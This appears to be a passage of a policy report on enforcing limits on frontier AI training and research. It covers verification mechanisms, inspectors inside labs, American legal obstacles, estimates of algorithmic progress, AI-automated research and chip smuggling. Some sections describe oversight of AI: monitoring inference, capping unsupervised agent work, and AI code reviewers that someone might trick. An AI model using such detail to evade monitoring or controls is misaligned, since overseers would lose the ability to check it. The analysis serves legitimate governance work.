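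The smallest estimate is partly opinion. David Luan, who headed Amazon's AGI research lab, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a giant amount of compute. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable overall figure for the people whose work matters. An intelligence service could track many of them, and Barnett adds that a government would find it hard to recruit top researchers for a secret project without anyone noticing they had gone.

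Most of them would probably stop voluntarily. Scher expects criminal penalties, social stigma and the loss of investment to cut the total effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its former level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the law will be enforced. If effort is proportional to the number of people, 50–500 of the 5,000 people at the top companies would continue, which could still include enough talent to build a frontier model by Luan's standard. But unless a state brought them together, they would be scattered across several countries and short of chips.

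Governments could also pay researchers to do something else. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center gave former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work, partly so that they wouldn't sell their skills. Each AI researcher would cost much more, but there are so few of them that the total would be small compared with what the labs spend on chips.

Watching people becomes much less useful if AI systems can do the research themselves.

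### Three kinds of violator and 28 ways to find them

Scher designs his checks around three kinds of violator:

- a secret state project with good security and perhaps its own hidden data centre
- an established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which is very good at building AI but generally obeys the law
- a rogue academic or small group, perhaps with ideological motives, which would probably make slow progress unless it discovered a new approach

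He lists 28 mechanisms for enforcing a research ban, in four groups:

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, monitoring software on work computers, review before publication |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, scanning what people use models for, allowing only approved models |
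| Spread of knowledge and models | 3 | Keeping existing methods secret, preventing the development and release of AI that can do AI research |

Companies are the easiest to check because inspectors know where they are. Scher favours checking them with automated methods. An AI system could read all of a company's code and report only possible violations, so human inspectors wouldn't see the company's other secrets. The inspectors would have to be sure that the company had handed over all its code and that nobody had tricked the AI system.

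Scher has most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work for detecting covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crime 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. An academic who broke the ban might also reveal it by publishing the results.

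Treaty powers to search sites may be weaker in practice than they appear. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no state has used this power. MIRI's draft treaty allows similar inspections only if its executive council agrees by consensus, so the United States or China could block a search of its own territory.

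Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because a state could use one to test ideas and to run AI systems that look for new ones. He is unsure how easy a research ban would be to verify overall. Several of his 28 mechanisms, especially the checks on chips, need a lot of development before anyone could use them.

### Inspectors inside the labs

Whole-lab inspection, AI Frontiers' proposal to put American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's labs, would need much less new technology. The inspectors could see everything, including messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but would have no control over the labs. According to AI Frontiers, most labs already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and log every experiment, so the companies would mainly have to give inspectors access to existing systems. AI tools could search the records for anything suspicious.

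Chip inspectors might establish that a cluster is training a model. Inspectors inside the lab could also find out what the model is for and whether the method is new, and they could question the people who designed it. Governments could then enforce much finer rules than a cap. For example, they could:

- audit the jobs that use the most compute, to see whether AI systems are doing AI research
- limit how long AI agents may work without supervision, and forbid them to start training runs
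- allow post-training that improves medical diagnosis but not general computer use

The obvious drawback is that each country would learn the other's methods. AI Frontiers argues that this would change little, because staff move between labs and talk, and foreign spies and hackers can steal most of the rest. This is probably true of the leading labs' simpler secrets. But letting inspectors learn advanced methods conflicts with another part of enforcement, since Scher wants to keep those methods secret so that covert projects can't use them. A Chinese inspector who learned OpenAI's best training methods could pass them to a hidden Chinese project, and an American inspector could likewise pass Chinese methods to a hidden American one.

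Governments would still have to search for hidden chips to find undeclared labs. Such a search would probably expose a project large enough to train a frontier model, but not a small research group.

### Would American courts allow it?

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine two main legal obstacles: who has the power to restrict research, and whether restrictions violate free speech.

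Brookings noted in 2023 that no American agency had clear authority to stop AI training. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of major political or economic significance, and whether to ban AI research is surely such a question. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied partly on the Defense Production Act, but that law exists to secure supplies for national defence, and Mark and Scher consider it too risky a basis for restricting research. Congress would have to pass a new law, as Sanders and Casar propose.

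That law would have to give an agency unusual freedom, because the list of forbidden topics would need frequent revision. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. Making a major rule is also slow. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a draft, the public usually gets 30–60 days to comment, and a final review can take another 90 days. Together, these steps can add seven or eight months to the time needed to write the rule and answer the comments. Congress could exempt the agency from most of them.

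Free speech is the harder problem. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write and discuss them, but probably not a model's weights, which only give instructions to a machine. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as an academic project, challenged a rule that required a licence to share it. Lower courts sided with him, but their rulings don't bind other courts.

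A law that classified AI research as secret would be a "prior restraint", an order that forbids speech in advance. Judges presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing classified documents about the Vietnam War. To win such a case, the government has to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 2025, Mark and Scher saw no demonstrated destruction by AI that would meet this test. The incidents of 2026 give the government better evidence that AI can be dangerous, but it would still have to connect a particular research paper to an imminent disaster.

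The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about the design of nuclear weapons "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 a federal judge used the act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Then a newspaper published much the same information, and the government dropped the case before a higher court could rule, so nobody knows whether the law is constitutional. A judge in an AI case would also have to rely on forecasts of the danger, whereas the judge in 1979 already knew what a hydrogen bomb could do.

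Courts are more tolerant of rules about what software does. They have upheld restrictions on code for making guns and on exports of nuclear simulation software. This suggests that Congress could ban running AI experiments on chips with less legal risk than banning papers about them. A licensing system would also have a better chance in court than outright secrecy if it had clear standards, quick decisions and court appeals, and if the government had to justify each refusal.

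But that would leave researchers free to publish ideas that somebody could test in secret or abroad. MIRI's draft closes this gap by prohibiting publication and teaching, but those prohibitions are the parts an American court would be most likely to strike down. Putting them in a treaty wouldn't protect them, because the Constitution overrides treaties. British courts couldn't do the same, because they can't strike down an Act of Parliament.

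### Surveillance and abuse of power

A strictly enforced ban would change researchers' lives considerably. Scher's mechanisms include regular interviews, lie detectors, monitoring software, and secure workplaces where phones aren't allowed. MIRI's draft would also track where researchers work, including some who have done nothing illegal but whose field is close to a prohibited one. Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials could do harm by applying the rules badly.

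Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarianism, but they argue that continuing to develop AI creates more. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They add that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear sites and restricts nuclear research. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries.

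Another argument for research bans is that governments would have to watch only tens of thousands of specialists, whereas if they capped training but let research continue, they might eventually have to watch everybody who owns a good computer.

How convincing this argument is depends mainly on how soon one expects superintelligence. Someone who expects it within a few years may reasonably prefer inspectors to a handful of all-powerful executives. If it is decades away, governments would be starting surveillance now to prevent a danger that might have had a less intrusive solution later.

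The safeguards are also weakest for researchers whose own governments abuse their power. MIRI's draft treaty lets a researcher's home government oversee interviews by foreign inspectors, which doesn't protect the researcher from that government. An authoritarian state could use the treaty as an excuse to interrogate any computer scientist it disliked, and other members might hesitate to object for fear of losing its cooperation.

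## How long would a cap last as training methods improve?

If training methods keep improving at the pace of recent years, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would probably prevent legal training runs from matching the abilities of late-2026 models for two to four years. A research ban could extend that to a decade or more, unless AI systems take over much of the research.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that training a model with some capability takes C FLOP today, that the law allows K, and that better methods divide the compute needed by a every year. Developers can then train the same capability legally after

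t = ln(C ÷ K) ÷ ln a

years. A reasonable value for C is 10^26, because Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than that, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed (a) | Fits under 10^25 FLOP (American bill) | Fits under 10^24 FLOP (Miotti's and MIRI's caps) | Within reach of 16 H100s running for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
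| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years | 2.7 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |

If the starting point is 10^27 FLOP, roughly the size of GPT-6 Astra's training run on Fithian's figures, the cap would last 2.1 years longer at a = 3 and one year longer at a = 10.

A government can keep lowering the cap, as Miotti expects in his treaty. The last column shows when that stops working. Under MIRI's draft, nobody monitors a cluster of 16 H100s, which can perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year at 40% utilisation. Once a dangerous model can be trained with that much compute, a lower cap is unenforceable unless inspectors also look for smaller clusters.

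The table covers capabilities that already exist. If AGI is still some way off, nobody knows its C. If training AGI would take 10^29 FLOP with today's methods, it would fit under a cap of 10^24 FLOP after 10.5 years at a = 3 or five years at a = 10.

### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

The usual estimate is that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated this from models released between 2012 and 2023, and counted only pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later phases of training. Scher fitted a line through the most efficient models of their time and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16–60 each year.

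There are good reasons to think this estimate is too high. Developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks, and some test questions leak into the training data. Newer models also reason at length before they answer, which shifts some of the compute from training to inference. But Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who debated the result with Scher, accepted that threefold is too low for this kind of catching up, and agreed with a looser version of the claim that puts the reduction at 10–30 times a year.

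Other evidence looks closer to the old figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates: Epoch AI's, in which the compute needed halves every eight months; a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; and a threefold figure from *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026). The last estimate concerns the cost of running models, not training them, so its agreement with the other two is weaker evidence about training. Gundlach and Lynch's team found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5–10 times a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They looked at open-weight models separately, to remove the effect of shrinking profit margins, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. They attributed the remaining improvement, about threefold a year, to better methods.

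Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but notes that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms.

For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This figure excludes the leading labs' secret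 methods and everything after pretraining, so it is probably a low estimate for the frontier.

A research ban would be harder to apply to work on data than to new network designs, which inspectors can put on a prohibited list. Much of the work on data is collecting, filtering and cleaning text, which thousands of ordinary companies do for other reasons. Developers can also use existing models to write new training data, which counts as inference rather than training.

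A government choosing a cap today should probably plan for a figure closer to 10 than to 3, because the threefold estimate leaves out the phases of training where OpenAI made most of its progress between 2023 and late 2025.

### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. It gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These losses are in natural logarithms, so the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

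Cotra and Denain (2026) wrote *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. They found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

This doesn't mean that a has risen sevenfold, because loss falls when a developer uses more compute as well as when its methods improve. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the acceleration came when OpenAI, after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, applied its accumulated research at once and added the compute it had been unable to use. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a smaller part to automation.

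Even the mundane explanation would weaken a cap. If a lab can store up two years of improvements, then developers will already know how to train more efficiently than any released model suggests when a government imposes the cap. Pachocki also thinks that many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027, as happened in mathematics. At a = 3, a single tenfold improvement would take 2.1 years off the 4.2 years of protection in the table, and a hundredfold improvement would remove all of it.

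Pachocki proposes limiting a model's loss instead of its training compute. Labs would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Better pretraining methods wouldn't weaken this limit, because they lower the loss and so bring developers to the limit sooner.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and IT之家 reports the figures he published. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single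 AI Speed Limit*, highlights two further problems from Kaplan's post. Labs would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, although it is difficult to do safely, and they could look for better ways to train while they waited.

A cap on FLOP at least covers reinforcement learning if the law includes every phase of training. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including capability tests on finished models, resident auditors, and a delay before a lab uses a new model to develop the next one. That combination is harder to game than any single number, but testing a finished model happens too late to prevent its training.

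### What would a research ban add?

Scher speculatively estimated that a ban would cut research effort to 1–10% of its former level. The crudest assumption is that progress, measured in logarithms, is proportional to effort. On that assumption, a cut to 10%, the mildest in that range, would reduce ln a to a tenth of its former value, and a cap would last ten times as long.

| a before the ban | No ban | A tenth of the effort, progress proportional to effort | A tenth of the effort, progress proportional to its square root |
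|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 42 years | 13 years |
| 10 | 2 years | 20 years | 6.3 years |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 11 years | 3.6 years |

The last column uses a square root because the proportional assumption probably overstates the ban's effect. Many researchers work on the same problems at the same time, so losing nine-tenths of them would reduce discoveries by less than nine-tenths. The square root is only an illustration, but even this modest change removes more than two-thirds of the time gained.

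The researchers who leave may also be less capable than those who stay, because a state that keeps a secret programme going will try to keep the best. Permitted research in medicine or robotics will sometimes produce a method that also works for general models, and the improvements labs have already stored up need no further research. However, a ban would disrupt the teams and shared tools that make individual researchers productive, so the remaining tenth might achieve less than a tenth of what the field did before.

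This analysis counts only human effort. If AI let each remaining researcher do ten times as much, the ban would gain no time under the proportional assumption.

### Would a cap slow progress by itself?

The most hopeful argument for a cap rests on small-model experiments by Gundlach and Fogelson's team, which suggested that the most valuable methods help large models far more than small ones. The team's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that most of the innovations they tested help equally at any scale, but that these together made training less than ten times more efficient over roughly a decade. If only such improvements continued under a cap, a hundredfold gain would take more than 20 years.

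The formula at the start of this section is also flawed because it assumes that a method gives the same gain at every scale. Some of the methods behind a model trained with 10^26 FLOP may work much less well at 10^24, so it could take longer than the table implies before developers can train an equally capable model under the cap.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, examines a similar argument about whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more chips. He agrees that dependence on scale would slow this down, but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months. Their training runs hardly grow in that time, so most of the improvement they measure must come from better methods. This is a fair reason to trust the companies' figures at their current scale, but it is less relevant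 to a cap that forces everyone to work at a hundredth of that scale.

Small-scale progress can also be quick. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they have made training 33 times faster since May 2024 through 82 successive improvements, which is more than fivefold a year over about two years. Some of the gain comes from using the chips better, which wouldn't help anyone stay under a cap on FLOP, and some of the tricks may work only for this task. Patel and Han's figure of 1.9-fold a year, also measured on small models, is probably a better guide to general progress at that scale. At that rate, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would last about seven years.

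OpenAI's chips could also do about 1,700 runs of 10^24 FLOP every month, if the rules allowed that many. Researchers trying to build the best possible model at 10^24 FLOP wouldn't need to know what works at 10^26. So a cap would probably slow progress in methods, perhaps to half its present pace in logarithmic terms, but is unlikely to bring progress close to zero.

### Running a model for longer

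A training cap doesn't limit inference scaling, the use of extra compute to get better answers from a finished model, which has contributed a good deal to recent progress. Gundlach and Lynch's team compared how fast test scores rose overall with how fast they rose when the cost of running the test was held fixed. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, about half of the improvement coincided with higher spending on inference. The share was much smaller for competition mathematics and software engineering. The cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles.

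Barnett points out that if a model becomes dangerous only with a huge amount of inference, the work may be feasible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring. But the cost of that inference doesn't stay high. If the price of a given level of performance keeps falling by a factor of 5–10 each year, a $3,000 task will cost $30–120 two years later. A cap would slow that fall, since part of it comes from newly trained models, but cheaper chips and better software for running old models would continue to lower the price.

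It isn't clear how far extra inference can take a model without further training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up when labs adopted reasoning models, but labs also began using much more reinforcement learning within the same few months, so the two effects are hard to separate. One test that showed no acceleration allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of work. This suggests that some of the apparent benefit of longer thinking comes from more training, which a cap would restrict.

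### A model that can do the research

The worst case for a cap is a model that can do AI research. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but that a cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards. If the model can find better training methods, running it is enough to reduce the compute needed to train its successor, even if everyone obeys the cap.

Barnett therefore counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe directly, if it could substantially help develop one that would, or if somebody could modify it to do either. Once a developer has trained such a model, controls on training are no longer enough. Governments would also have to monitor inference, either by looking for forbidden work such as AI research or by making sure that chips run only approved models. They would have to find and monitor much smaller clusters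 too.

Nobody knows how to prove to another government that every copy of a model has been deleted. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training creates many copies, because developers run the model on many groups of chips at once and regularly save its state. Even a complete log of the training run wouldn't prove that every copy was gone, since somebody could have extracted the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, which would be easier for the developer than for an outside thief. So even if a government deleted every copy, its rivals would have reason to suspect that it had kept one.

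The problem would be worse if a dangerous model were published or stolen. MIRI's treaty would leave a cluster of sixteen H100s unmonitored, and with 1.28 terabytes of memory, such a cluster could just about hold a one-terabyte model. Barnett considers it almost impossible to reverse the development or release of a dangerous model, or general progress in training methods. He considers the spread of chips only difficult to reverse.

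He also sees no reliable way to predict when a model will cross the line, and he recommends acting early, which is sensible if no model has crossed it yet.

### How much of the research does AI already do?

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusions.

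Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if it includes models from other labs. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

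If AI assistance lets researchers make a year's progress on training methods in six months, a threefold yearly gain becomes ninefold, and a cap that would have lasted 4.2 years lasts 2.1. The assistance comes from running models that already exist, so a cap on training wouldn't remove it.

People still direct AI research. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that AI speeds up this research mainly by helping researchers, with some signs that it will soon contribute more fully autonomously. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about this several times during the investigation.

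Employees using the most capable internal model gave much higher estimates, reporting that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is hard to reconcile with a doubling of the overall pace, unless they overestimate the benefit or something else, such as waiting for experiments, now holds them up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions an eightfold rise still implies that individual researchers are more than twice as productive.

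Other evidence suggests that AI is still limited at doing research on its own. When METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve the NanoGPT record, the best two managed gains of only about 1% and 1.5%, The Decoder reports. People had achieved each 1% for about $2,500. However, the record was already highly optimised, and the best two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, are well behind the best ones now. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks imply, and that the gap between forecasts and reality is growing. This is a strong argument against expecting full automation next year, but it doesn't refute the doubling at Anthropic, which doesn't require AI to work alone for long.

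So AI already speeds up research at a leading lab considerably, but probably can't yet replace the researchers. Whether that meets Barnett's definition depends on what counts as substantial help. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic has since trained stronger models. A government that adopted a training cap now would have to decide immediately whether Anthropic could keep using those models for research. If it could, the cap would erode at the new, faster pace from the first day.

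## Could companies or smugglers get round the limits?

Smugglers would probably get thousands of chips past any ban, and a thousand chips can perform more than 10^24 FLOP in about a month. Secretly training a model at today's frontier would be much harder, at least for a company. The closest thing to a real test is the American effort to keep advanced chips out of China. Smugglers have evaded it on a huge scale, yet Chinese developers still have far less compute than their American rivals.

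### Four years of export controls

The US Commerce Department first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The limit depended partly on how fast chips could exchange data, so Nvidia complied by selling China the H800, which exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek used H800s to train V3. In October 2023 the department switched to limiting performance density, roughly a chip's computing power for its size, and extended its licensing requirements to 43 countries to catch indirect sales, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes.

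Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the new rule. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted those too in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The US government relented in July, and the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports itself. The Trump administration had also dropped a Biden rule that would have required licences worldwide, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

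In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let China buy the H200, a much stronger chip. According to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), officials would decide each application individually, and shipments to China could not exceed half of those to American customers. The chips also had to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, which let the government collect a 25% tariff. By one estimate, China could buy just under a million H200s this way, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were expected to make in 2026.

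Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 US-approved H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The Chinese government wants its companies to buy domestic chips. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, Nvidia stopped the shipments in November without giving a reason, after selling $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in a single quarter. Beijing therefore caused part of China's shortage in 2026, which makes it harder to say what the American controls achieved.

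Chinese companies could also rent the same chips abroad. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that American officials used to treat rented computing as a service outside export controls. A rule released on 16 November 2026 ended that policy. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the rule requires a licence when a data centre anywhere gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Some operators that already rent out more than this have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

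### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Estimates of smuggling have to start from the cases that journalists and prosecutors find. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, CNAS, 2025) multiplies the likely number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. That second number ranges from about 200 to 12,000, so the total for 2024 is very uncertain.

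Epoch AI used a similar calculation and a second one based on public allegations of diverted or missing chips. These allegations came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and scaled it up to allow for unnoticed smuggling. The table also includes an estimate by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk.

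| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from diverted chips | 2024–2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from dealers' sales | 2024–2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 2024–2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

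The combined median estimate of smuggled compute is about a third of all the AI compute in China. At the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

The estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used the CNAS model of dealers. Epoch AI also had to guess what share of diverted chips is discovered. It chose a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range of 10–80%. That range alone could change the total eightfold.

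Two cases account for nearly 90% of the alleged diversion in Epoch AI's list. One concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose Malaysian data centres reportedly held tens of thousands fewer chips than it had imported. Epoch AI allows that none of the missing chips may have reached China.

In the other case, American prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion of servers to China, including Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that the defendants ordered the servers through a company in Southeast Asia, supplied false documents and showed auditors non-working copies, as Scannell (2026) reports in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*. Supermicro, which is not named in the indictment, said that the alleged conduct broke its rules. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to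 sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one defendant, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October and that Liaw denies the charges.

Prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million of the servers to China, but Epoch AI reads other parts of the indictment as implying that at least half of the total went there. Half would be about 70,000 H100-equivalents. If these had all been in one data centre running at 40% utilisation, they could have performed 10^24 FLOP in ten hours and matched Grok 4's training compute in seven months.

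Smuggled chips don't usually end up in one place, though. Epoch AI cites reporting from 2024 on buyers who ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and on one order of 2,000.

### The price of a smuggled server

Black-market prices are better evidence than arrest numbers of how well enforcement works. The table gives prices for a server with eight B300s, which are among Nvidia's most powerful chips.

| Date | Price in China | Price in the United States | Ratio |
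|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | $500,000 | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | 1.8 |
| November 2026 | 22 million yuan ($3 million) | $500,000–1.2 million | 2.5–6 |

The figures up to April come from The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* (2026). The later Chinese price comes from Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report. Reported American prices for November vary considerably. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* gives $500,000–600,000, while the listings cited by the South China Morning Post start at $770,000.

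In late 2025, the export ban added about 14% to the price a Chinese buyer paid, less than many countries charge in sales tax. Industry sources told Reuters that the Supermicro prosecution and a wider crackdown on smuggling had since severely reduced supply. Chinese demand for computing also rose sharply, so enforcement doesn't explain the whole price increase. Still, prices in the United States rose much less, so a few prosecutions and one new rule probably did more to raise Chinese prices than the previous three years of controls.

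The earlier formula for price rises gives a rough estimate of the delay. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer with a fixed budget who had to buy all its compute at 2.5 to 6 times the normal price would be delayed by five to nine months. Most Chinese developers have other sources of compute, so their delay should be shorter.

Selling these servers isn't illegal within China, and dealers in Shenzhen quote prices to strangers. If China joined a treaty and enforced it, its police would be looking for those dealers. A ban that both countries want is therefore easier to enforce than an export ban whose target country welcomes the smugglers.

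### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, or about 9% of the world's total. OpenAI's data centres alone hold about 1.7 million. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*, heads of Chinese labs at a Beijing conference in January 2026 blamed limited compute for being behind and estimated that American infrastructure was 10 to 100 times the size of China's. Epoch AI's figures support only the bottom of that range. Neither comparison includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

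The gap between the models is smaller. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a later Epoch AI comparison that found a gap of six to seven months, and suggests that it could widen to nine.

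Benchmark scores give a less consistent picture. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% in October, based on LiveBench test scores of 81.1 for a DeepSeek model and 83.4 for an Anthropic one. On Artificial Analysis's index, Anthropic's best public model now scores 65 and the best Chinese model scores 47. Percentage gaps depend heavily on how hard the questions are, so estimates in months are more useful here.

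The Chinese labs' lag of half a year is shorter than the difference in compute would suggest. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a country with a tenth of the compute should be about a year behind. Chinese labs made up some of the difference by concentrating their chips on current projects and by using the leading labs' methods and model outputs.

### Did the controls slow China or spur it on?

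Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the controls will largely fail to slow Chinese AI because developers adapt. DeepSeek, for example, used less memory and trained on artificial data. Z.ai says a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, perform as well as models three or four times as large. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks China's skill at fitting models to the hardware it has could make the controls less effective.

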